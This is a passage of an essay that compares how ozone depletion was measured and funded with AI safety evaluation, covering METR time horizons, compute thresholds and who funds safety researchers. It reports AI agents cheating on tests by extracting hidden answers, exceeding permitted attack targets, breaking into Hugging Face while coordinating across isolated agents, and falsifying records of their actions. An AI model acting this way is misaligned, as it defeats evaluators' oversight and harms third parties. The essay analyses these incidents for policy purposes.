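Ω is the amount of ozone in a vertical column of air. I₁ and I₂ are the intensities of the two wavelengths at the ground, and I₁⁰ and I₂⁰ are their intensities above the atmosphere. The two α terms describe how strongly ozone absorbs each wavelength, and μ allows for the longer path that light takes when the sun is low. The more the first wavelength has faded relative to the second, the more ozone there is.

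Scientists measure the amount of ozone overhead in Dobson units. A hundred units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at sea-level pressure and 0°C, and a typical reading is about 300. Many stations have kept these records since the late 1950s, so a scientist in 1985 could compare October readings in Antarctica with those from nearly thirty years earlier.

Scientists could also measure CFCs in the air. By 1972 the British scientist James Lovelock had found that the atmosphere held about as much of them as the chemical industry had ever produced, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning*. So almost nothing was removing them from the lower air, which made Rowland wonder where they would end up. Production figures were also available. American manufacturers made 750 million pounds (about 340,000 tonnes) of CFCs in 1976, and 55 per cent went into aerosol sprays.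 The companies reported these totals themselves, but if they had left out a large share, the air would have contained more CFCs than they had reported making.

Ozone scientists could measure ozone very well but had only a rough idea of how many people its loss would harm. The Los Angeles Times reports that in 1974, studies by the US National Academy of Sciences linked a 5 per cent loss of ozone to 8,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Molina and Rowland's upper figure for a 10 per cent loss was ten times as high, so the estimates must have rested on quite different assumptions.

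### The hole and the satellite that missed it

The British Antarctic Survey began measuring ozone at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, in the 1950s. The October average stayed near 300 Dobson units until the early 1970s, then fell to around 200 by 1984. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin at first suspected their ageing instrument, but a replacement gave the same low readings, and they reported the fall in *Nature* in May 1985.

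NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since late 1978. Its software flagged anything below 180 units as a probable error, because nobody had ever seen ozone so low, but it did not discard those readings, as the popular story claims. In 1984, NASA scientists noticed a cluster of flagged readings over the continent. They checked them against the American ground station at the South Pole, which was reporting about 300 units. The satellite looked wrong, but the station's figures turned out to be faulty. After the British paper appeared, Richard Stolarski and his NASA colleagues reexamined the satellite data and in 1986 published maps showing that the loss covered the whole continent.

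Good instruments did not guarantee that anyone would see the ozone hole promptly. The satellite team had accurate readings but also an understandable reason to distrust them. A second group, with a different instrument and its own long record, made the low readings much harder to dismiss as an error.

### What the Ozone Trends Panel did with the data

A second alarming claim from 1985 fared worse. Scientists using satellite data reported that ozone was falling by about 1 per cent a year worldwide, and by about 3 per cent a year at an altitude of about 50 kilometres. The Ozone Trends Panel, which announced its findings in March 1988, examined both this claim and the Antarctic one.

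More than 100 scientists took part. Most earlier reviews had relied on published papers, but Watson and colleagues reanalysed nearly all the original measurements of ozone from the ground and from space. They applied a single method of error analysis to the records of ozone at different heights. They also allowed for natural changes, such as the solar cycle and a reversal of the winds over the equator that happens roughly every two years. They then compared the remaining change in ozone with the losses that models predicted.

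The panel rejected the earlier satellite trends. A plate that reflects sunlight into the two ozone instruments on Nimbus-7 had degraded in space, and the earlier analysts had made wrong assumptions about how fast. The panel recalibrated the satellite readings against ground measurements taken nearby at almost the same time, and found that ozone fell by 2 to 3 per cent between October 1978 and October 1985. Theory predicted that the weakening sun alone would cause a fall of 0.7 to 2 per cent over those years, so the sun might explain anything from about a quarter of the loss to all of it.

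The ground stations provided better evidence because their records were longer. Between 1969 and 1986, average ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north, a band that includes most of the United States and Europe, fell by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent. The winter loss was 2.3 to 6.2 per cent, while most models had predicted only 0.8 to 2.0 per cent at similar latitudes. Over Antarctica in spring, more than half the ozone in the whole column had gone. The panel said the ground data were not good enough to give trends for the tropics or most of the southern hemisphere.

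The panel corrected the satellite data, which meant giving up the most alarming global figure available, and still found a larger ozone loss than the models had predicted. Governments had more reason to believe the remaining figures because the scientists had been willing to discard one that would have helped the case for controls.

### Forecasts were far less reliable

Before 1985, the argument for controlling CFCs depended on forecasts of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if emissions stayed constant. The National Academy of Sciences revised its estimate several times.

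| Year of the Academy's report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% |
| 1979 | About 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimate more than doubled in three years and then fell by about four-fifths in five years. It changed mostly because chemists kept remeasuring the speed of reactions in the laboratory, not because the atmosphere had changed. Each correction changed the models' results. In 1977, for example, chemists found that one reaction involving nitric oxide ran many times faster than they had thought. In the models, this left more chlorine in its active form, so the predicted ozone loss went up. Later corrections to other reactions brought it down again.

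The Academy's forecast of ozone loss was at its lowest in 1984, one year before the British announced the hole. None of the models included the reactions on ice clouds that were already destroying ozone over Antarctica, so a minister who followed the Academy's estimates closely would have grown less worried while the damage was under way.

Critics of AI safety often complain that nobody can forecast catastrophe with any precision. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from AGI is not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate it. Ozone forecasters had laboratory chemistry to work from and still failed to predict the most important ozone loss. Their failure supports the critics' doubts about any particular estimate, but it doesn't justify waiting on the assumption that the estimate is too high.

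### A unit for regulators

To add up different chemicals, the Montreal Protocol weights each one by its ozone depletion potential (ODP), the amount of ozone that a tonne of it destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-11 therefore has an ODP of 1.0. The treaty gives CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, an ODP of 0.8, and halon 1301, a gas for putting out fires, an ODP of 10.

Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 a year:

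(100 × 1.0) + (50 × 0.8) = 140 ODP-tonnes

A 50 per cent cut reduces the country's allowance to 70 ODP-tonnes. The country can halve its output of both CFC-11 and CFC-113, or it can stop making CFC-113 and make 70 tonnes of CFC-11. The treaty limits the total, so the country can look for the cheapest way to meet it.

ODP values also come from models, but they were more reliable than the unstable forecasts because an ODP is a ratio of one gas's damage to that of CFC-11. If a wrong reaction rate makes a model exaggerate the damage from CFC-113, the model will usually exaggerate the damage from CFC-11 as well, and much of the error cancels out. Scientists could therefore be fairly sure which gas was worse, and by how much, without knowing how much ozone the world would lose.

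The nearest equivalent in AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For the usual kind of language model there is a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the European threshold.

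Regulators can count training operations about as easily as tonnes of gas, but there is no agreed way to convert the count into a measure of harm. Two models trained with the same amount of compute may differ greatly in what information about viruses they can provide, how well their safeguards work and who can use them. As training methods improve, developers can also reach the same level of ability with fewer operations, so a model below the threshold may match one that was above it a few years earlier. Adding the counts for separate models is not useful either. Two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each are both under the threshold, and it would be strange to treat them as a single model that exceeds it.

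Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has units like degrees Celsius, each of which always means the same amount of extra heat. Ten more points on a test might be a large improvement or a trivial one, depending on the test and on where the model started. If he is right, the problem goes well beyond compute, and statements such as "AI improved twice as much this year" have no clear meaning until someone says what they counted.

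*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) nevertheless defends thresholds based on compute and cost. A crude threshold is good enough for some purposes. If exceeding it only obliges a developer to test a model and report the results, a mistake leads to some extra paperwork. A treaty requiring countries to halve their training compute would need much better grounds for believing that this would halve the danger.

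### What AI safety researchers can measure

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model should complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task, normally six times, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

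p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person t hours. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which that chance is one half, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Readers often mistake it for how long the model works, but agents usually finish much faster than people do. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The people METR hires probably take longer than regular employees would, because they come to each task without an employee's background.

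METR has to keep changing the test as models improve. In January 2026 it introduced a revised set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR (2026) reported that the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error. But METR could not retest some older models because their developers had withdrawn them, whereas the Ozone Trends Panel could go back to readings from the 1960s and correct them.

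By May the revised set was also too easy for the best models. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that any value above 16 hours, about two working days, was unreliable. METR needs tasks that a model sometimes fails in order to place the curve accurately, and it had few that were long enough.

Researchers also test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. In the ExploitGym test, an agent has to use a specified flaw to take control of a piece of software. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be exploited in that way. If an evaluator does not know which ones, the raw score understates what the model can do. Even a high score would not show how much damage the model could cause outside the laboratory, because real attackers face defenders who notice and respond.

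The third kind of evaluation looks at how a model tends to behave. OpenAI built one to test whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public product's safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time. The later GPT-6 Astra never did. That could be real progress, or Astra may have recognised the test. Casper and colleagues raise a further difficulty, citing a study which found that many tests meant to show whether models are harmless reflected how capable the models were in general.

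### When the model interferes with the test

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it met a problem that has no counterpart in ozone science. METR counts it as cheating when an agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated those attempts.

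| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is more than twenty times the lowest. When METR left the attempts out, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval stretched to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you stand on it barefoot and over 3,000 when you wear boots.

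METR (2026) did not consider any of the three values robust. It still concluded, mainly from other test scores supplied by OpenAI and from the long-term trend in AI progress, that the model could not fully automate AI research. That judgement may well have been sound, but METR had to make it largely without its own measurements.

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, which matters most for tests of behaviour. METR was still reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because OpenAI had caught and reported the incidents. It added that it could become more worried if later models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. By that reasoning, Astra's perfect score a few months later is hard to interpret. A low reading on a Dobson instrument might mean the instrument is broken, but ozone does not change its behaviour in response to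 being measured.

### The newest measurements

METR published a larger set of tests on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) ends with "and are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on the technology publication The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

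Results were much weaker where the work called for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Training a model to choose good research questions is much harder because it may take months to learn whether a choice was right.

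OpenAI's internal figures also suggest that test results overstate what models can do at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks at the company without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the working week in The Information's report refers to METR's usual 50 per cent success rate, the same kind of model manages tasks about ten times longer in METR's tests than in real work at OpenAI.

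Ramez Naam, a technology writer, takes figures like these as proof that the famous charts are misleading. He argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between real work and forecasts based on METR's chart is growing. He has a good case against reading the chart as a forecast of what AI will do in a workplace. But part of the gap is probably due to how task length is measured. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code may need four hours for a job that would take one of METR's contractors several days. The internal success rates also at least roughly doubled in seven months, so they offer little comfort to someone worried about the trend.

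### Who holds the instruments

Public bodies ran most of the ozone instruments. The British Antarctic Survey owned the Halley Bay record, NASA owned the satellite, and national weather services and research institutes ran many of the ground stations. A scientist who doubted a result could look at the readings, as the Trends Panel did on a large scale. Industry's main private information was its production figures, which scientists could check against measurements of the air.

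AI developers have the models, the records of what the models do inside the company, and much of the best data on how people use them. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) notes that nobody systematically collects or publishes information on what current systems can do and what effects they have. A scientific assessment that relies on peer-reviewed work will therefore tend to describe outdated models. If it asks companies for newer data, their commercial and legal interests may influence what they share.

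In an early example from Casper and colleagues, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the causes, so outside researchers could learn little from the episode. Developers have since become more willing to let outsiders evaluate their models, but they set the conditions. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but also that the public should not treat such an evaluation as robust formal oversight.

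METR had much deeper access at Anthropic when it studied, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. It used data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was, by October, improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI use, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

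Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, a reasonable concern that many AI safety researchers would share. CFC makers also had trade secrets, but scientists could measure the ozone layer without knowing them.

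Casper and colleagues conclude that AI regulation should first produce evidence. They argue that if governments insist on strong evidence before taking any action, they will neglect harms that are hard to measure and reward companies that disclose little. They mention the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown safely nine times before it exploded. Their opponents reply that costly rules still need evidence of a particular risk. The two positions are partly compatible, since governments can agree to gather evidence before they agree on controls, as they did in the Vienna Convention.

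### The Hugging Face intrusion as a possible ozone hole

AI safety researchers had long lacked a record of AI systems causing trouble outside the laboratory without being asked to. Some of the 2026 incidents provided one. The largest happened in July, when OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to examine what the agents had done.

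For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had managed to communicate, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the intrusion. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The Decoder had first reported, based on OpenAI's account, that they were trying to steal the test's solutions.

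These details support part of the misaligned-goals account. The agents understood that the intrusion was outside their task and still took part, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions. But in the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not the people in charge. The evidence fits Stuart Russell's warning about getting exactly what you ask for much better than it fits the idea of systems with lasting ambitions of their own.

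There are at least two possible explanations. One is that a faulty test pushed the agents into cheating by giving them tasks that nobody could do. The other is that training had taught them to pursue a score regardless of limits, in which case similar behaviour should turn up elsewhere. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, which is some evidence for the second explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol's 48 per cent in OpenAI's later test is weaker evidence, since that test also used difficult or impossible tasks. Both explanations could be right if training created the tendency and the faulty test brought it out.

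Wijk and colleagues could not settle the matter. They had agreed with OpenAI to leave out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. OpenAI also chose the dates the researchers examined. The researchers could not run new tests on the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. In 1987, by contrast, scientists who disagreed about the Antarctic ozone hole could send an aircraft into it when it returned that spring.

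About 7 per cent of the agents' transcripts contained some falsified actions, although every case the investigators found was small and easy to spot. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. This meant relying on a model under investigation to interpret the evidence, a problem that scientists did not face with the Halley Bay ozone readings. The investigators checked what they could by hand and had no sign that the model had misled them, but they could not rule it out.

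The comparison with the ozone hole therefore works only in part. Like the hole, the intrusion replaced a hypothetical with something that had happened, and outsiders confirmed the main facts within weeks. But the hole was a large loss of the ozone that scientists feared losing, and it appeared in a record of nearly thirty years. The intrusion was a single event, and experts still dispute what it implies about much more capable systems. Ozone scientists also measured a loss they had not predicted and then had to find the mechanism, whereas AI safety researchers had predicted for years that systems would cheat to satisfy a badly designed goal, and they still have no agreed measure of how close such behaviour is to becoming a disaster.

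METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. A log that every developer kept in the same way for several years would be closer to the Halley Bay record than a report on any one incident is. The counts would need careful interpretation, because a company that looks harder will find more incidents, and one that runs ten times as many agents should expect more even if each agent is equally safe. For the counts to be comparable, companies would have to publish how much their agents had worked and how closely they had watched them, and developers treat much of that information as confidential.

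## Who employs and funds the experts

CFC manufacturers were paying for research into the environmental effects of their gases two years before Molina and Rowland argued that the gases destroy ozone. In July 1972 DuPont invited the other producers to a seminar on the ecology of fluorocarbons. DuPont wrote that the industry was releasing almost a billion pounds of these gases a year and that it would be prudent to find out how they affected plants and animals. Fifteen companies sent representatives and set up a research programme, run by a committee called the Fluorocarbon Program Panel, under the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body. Most leading ozone scientists worked for universities or public agencies, but the manufacturers now paid for some of the research done there.

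### What the manufacturers' money bought

Block, Magid and Ward (1985), in *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere*, describe the programme from the industry's side. Each supporting company had one vote on the panel, which by June 1985 had reviewed about 580 research proposals and funded projects worth $16.9 million. Almost a third of the money went to atmospheric measurements. Most of the rest paid for laboratory chemistry, computer models and studies of where the gases came from and where they ended up.

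A company that chooses research projects can steer a field by paying for harmless questions, without altering any results. The panel does not seem to have done this. Block and colleagues say its projects were overwhelmingly in areas that official reviews had recommended for further study, and the list of projects supports this. In a 1984 project, a chemist at the University of California, Riverside, set out to measure how chlorine nitrate reacts with hydrogen chloride. The same reaction on the surface of ice clouds later proved central to the ozone hole. Chemists already suspected that solid surfaces sped it up, but the Riverside chemist treated this as interference from the walls of the apparatus and used large chambers to minimise it.

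Industry funding does little to explain this blind spot, because industry's critics made the same assumption as its grantees. In *Neil Harris*, Brysse (2009) interviewed one of Rowland's former doctoral students, who remembered a colleague in Rowland's laboratory failing to get a good measurement of a similar reaction, between chlorine nitrate and water. The colleague and Rowland both thought they had made a mistake, but a surface was affecting the result.

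The panel also paid university statisticians to look for a decline in ozone. In February 1986 the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Recent Research Results and Ongoing and Planned Research Programmes* gave UNEP the statisticians' estimates for 1970 to 1984. A team from Chicago and Wisconsin found a fall of 0.26 per cent per decade, with a margin of error of 0.92 either way. A Princeton team found a fall of 0.70 per cent, with a margin of 0.82. Neither team could rule out that ozone had stayed the same.

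Two years later the Ozone Trends Panel reported a clear loss of ozone over the northern mid-latitudes. Harris did much of that analysis while still a student. He told Brysse that earlier methods gave little weight to the winter months, when most of the ozone was disappearing. He found the pattern by calculating each month's average separately. He also had more years of data and better-corrected records, so the industry-funded statisticians could have missed the loss even if they had no wish to please their sponsors.

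They were also part of a joint team that found ozone had fallen by about 0.32 per cent a year, with a margin of 0.17, from 1970 to 1981 at altitudes of 38 to 43 kilometres, where models predicted the largest percentage loss from CFCs. The manufacturers probably did not welcome this result, but they would have found it hard to suppress even if they had wanted to, because the team included scientists from two US government agencies, NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

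The industry's interests are easier to see in its advice to governments. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981) opened its summary for UNEP by reporting that ozone measurements showed slight increases. In June 1985, a month after the British reported the ozone hole, Block and colleagues repeated the industry's view that the theory deserved serious concern but that there was time for more experiments "without significant risk to the health and welfare of the population". The models that the panel funded gave this view some support, since they predicted a loss of only about half a per cent by 2005. But chemistry cannot determine how much risk the public should accept while scientists do more work, and the companies making that judgement profited from the delay.

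### Why the money did not decide the findings

Scientists outside the programme could check its work by repeating the laboratory measurements or reanalysing the ozone records. The 1985 summary lists more than 25 pages of publications, mostly papers in refereed journals. A manufacturer could pay for a study of the stratosphere but could not stop anyone else from studying it.

Governments also paid for research. In 1977 the US Congress required NASA to report every two years on the state of the upper atmosphere, according to NASA's *Present state of knowledge of the upper atmosphere 1988* (1988), and NASA ran a research programme alongside the reports. Public spending on ozone is hard to add up because satellites and weather stations also served other purposes. As a rough comparison, the manufacturers expected to commit about $1.8 million to research worldwide in 1986, and the Los Angeles Times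 reports that Rowland alone was managing $800,000 in federal grants two years later. His grants may have covered several years, but his university laboratory clearly didn't need the panel's money to keep running.

Some companies saw public funding as a threat. Andersen and colleagues write that the industry worked behind the scenes to discourage federal agencies from funding ozone research likely to count against CFCs, and to blacklist professors and students who used science to argue for controls. The same industry also paid for honest research, yet tried to punish some of the people who drew conclusions from it. These efforts mostly failed to change the findings because the scientists had other employers and funders.

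### What speaking out cost Rowland

Rowland was a full professor and the founding chairman of his department when he began studying CFCs. The US Atomic Energy Commission had funded his research on radioactive atoms for years, and he first heard about Lovelock's CFC measurements at one of its meetings. According to *F. Sherwood Rowland* (Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara, 2022), federal energy money paid for some of his earliest CFC studies. He could therefore pursue an alarming idea without depending on a chemical company for employment or funding.

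Rowland's professional life still suffered. Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues write that invitations to give seminars stopped for almost a decade, and that few graduate students or postdoctoral researchers applied to work with him. They were his friends and colleagues, and one of them joined his laboratory as a student in 1978, so he was not completely isolated. But other accounts agree with theirs. The New Statesman (2012) reports that he went twelve years without an invitation to speak to industry groups, and that other chemists shunned him for supporting a ban. Even Lovelock, whose measurements had prompted Rowland's thinking, felt that Rowland was going too far.

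In 1977 the president of an aerosol company suggested that the KGB's "Ministry of Disinformation" was orchestrating the criticism of CFCs. Industry officials followed Rowland to talks and asked hostile questions. Rowland noticed that government and industry panels rarely invited him after 1978. A senior EPA official told the Los Angeles Times that the agency had come under pressure to either leave him out of meetings or bring in an industry scientist to counter him. Kevin Fay, who ran a lobby group for CFC manufacturers and users, questioned Rowland's objectivity, asking, "When you have been an advocate, does that color your scientific judgment?"

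Fay's question was fair, and some scientists who respected Rowland also worried about it. Robert Watson, who chaired the Trends Panel, wanted Rowland on it and did not think him biased. But Brysse recalls that Watson knew some policy-makers might see a familiar campaigner's name on a report and assume they knew what it would say. Rowland believed he had served on so few assessments because of his advocacy. Even without industry pressure, an organiser could leave him out to protect a report's reputation, and the panel would lose one of the people who knew most about the subject.

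DuPont used the same idea of neutrality to its advantage in March 1988. An American television news programme had invited Rowland to discuss ozone with an environmental scientist and someone from DuPont. DuPont's public affairs manager complained that the panel would just set environmentalists against business, and suggested replacing one of the two critics with a "true, objective scientist", Watson. The programme dropped Rowland. On the day of the planned broadcast, DuPont called for a total phase-out of CFCs, the same policy it had treated Rowland as too partisan for supporting.

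Rowland kept his job, laboratory and grants. The National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1978, and ten years later he was still presenting at least ten scientific papers a year. The industry could reduce his audience and make his life unpleasant, but it did not employ him or control his access to the air he was measuring.

### The DuPont scientist on the Ozone Trends Panel

Mack McFarland studied atmospheric ozone at NOAA before joining DuPont in 1983. Watson and colleagues list him and Rowland among the 31 members of the Trends Panel. He worked on the chapter about changes in total ozone, which Rowland led. A suspicious observer might have expected him to find reasons for doubt and delay.

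Harris remembered McFarland quite differently. He told Brysse that McFarland and NASA's Richard Stolarski were both very good at asking questions that moved a discussion forward, while other people's questions only made colleagues more stubborn. He also found McFarland easy to work with. This is one man's memory after more than twenty years, but Harris had been in the meetings and had no obvious reason to flatter DuPont.

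McFarland had little power to block the panel's conclusions. He was one member of a large public review, and if he had made a bad argument for the company, many other members could have explained why it was wrong. He could do more inside DuPont, where managers may have found it easier to believe unwelcome news from their own scientist than from Rowland.

It is uncertain how much McFarland influenced DuPont. *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D* (McFarland, 2007) tells a committee of the US House of Representatives that DuPont decided to phase out CFCs because of the Trends Panel's report and its own evaluation of the science. *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the company gave much the same reason at the time. But McFarland was testifying as a DuPont manager, and companies like to attribute profitable or unavoidable decisions to their respect for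 science. DuPont also lent him to UNEP for two years. Someone worried about industry influence could object to that arrangement, but his presence on the Trends Panel did not weaken its findings.

### Who pays AI safety researchers

AI safety has no official headcount. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, lists the organisations that work on the subject and estimates how many people at each do so full-time. The total is about 600 technical researchers and 500 people in policy and other non-technical work. These numbers are rough, partly because it is unclear who at a developer should count as working on safety. An engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Counting by organisation also tends to miss professors who work on safety only part-time.

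Industry's share of AI research as a whole is better documented. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) examines where new PhDs went to work, who built the largest models, and who wrote the papers at leading conferences.

| What they counted | Earlier share in industry | Later share in industry |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who took jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
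| The largest AI models, by number of parameters | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Papers at leading conferences with at least one industry author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |

These figures predate ChatGPT and cover all AI research, so they don't show how many safety researchers work for developers today. They do show that universities still contributed to most conference papers in 2020, while industry built nearly all the largest models. A university researcher therefore usually has to study what a company chooses to release.

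Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how money has moved safety research in the same direction. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than a university can afford. A typical doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Safety researchers therefore increasingly work for AI developers or for non-profits, which can move faster than universities and offer more freedom than companies.

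Those non-profits need donors, because US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment work. The best-known donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Transformer calculated that Coefficient had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with "navigating transformative AI". That total includes grants to universities and individuals, and the label covers more than safety research. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of such close ties somewhat more believable.

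Coefficient has had close links with two developers. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its leaders joined OpenAI's board. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune provides most of Coefficient's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers, and it has also hired former Coefficient staff. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these conflicts of interest in good faith. Still, a minister seeking a second opinion on a developer might find that the second expert had worked with the first and relied on the same donor.

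A donor's influence need not favour the companies. Coefficient funds this work because it thinks advanced AI may be very dangerous, so people who think the danger is exaggerated have less reason to apply and perhaps less chance of a grant. Transformer quotes researchers who warned that people worried about AI may read too much into experiments on "scheming", in which a model appears to pursue hidden aims. They compared this with the 1970s, when scientists who hoped to teach apes language read too much into the animals' signs. So a policy-maker has to allow for two possible biases, since developers may play down the danger and some researchers funded by philanthropy may exaggerate it. These biases may not cancel out, and nobody knows how large either is.

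Ozone scientists had public funding as an alternative to industry money. In AI safety, the main alternative is a small group of donors, so one donor's change of mind could affect a large part of the field at once.

### How a developer could steer its experts

A developer can capture its safety researchers without ordering anyone to lie. It can influence them at several stages, from hiring them to letting them speak in public, and there is much better evidence of this at some stages than at others.

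A developer could hire only the researchers whose views suit it. There seems to be no well-documented case of a developer rejecting a safety researcher for being too worried, and it would be difficult to prove. Selection can also happen without any decision by the company, because people who think nobody should build such systems rarely apply to companies that build them. A poll of a developer's safety staff would then find few supporters of a ban, even if every employee spoke freely. The effect is limited, since many people join because they are worried.

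There is better evidence about how employers affect researchers' choice of topics. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff from policy, communications and legal teams combed through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Researchers learned to expect this, and some avoided projects they thought the company would never let them publish, which left no paper to suppress. This is one anonymous account, and OpenAI's practice may have varied between teams and over time. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, said he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but doubted this would be as easy now.

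Developers may also influence what researchers elsewhere study. Many young researchers have taken up mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal parts do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. Two academics offered a more mundane explanation: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Researchers may also find the problem interesting. Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its work in the area, so the leading developers do not agree on its value.

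Control of publication can distort the record even if every published paper is accurate. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If a company publishes nine of every ten reassuring results but only two of every ten alarming ones, a reader who trusts every paper will think the company's findings are more reassuring than they are. The CFC panel's grantees published in refereed journals, and any company that wanted to hide their results would have had to persuade 18 others to agree.

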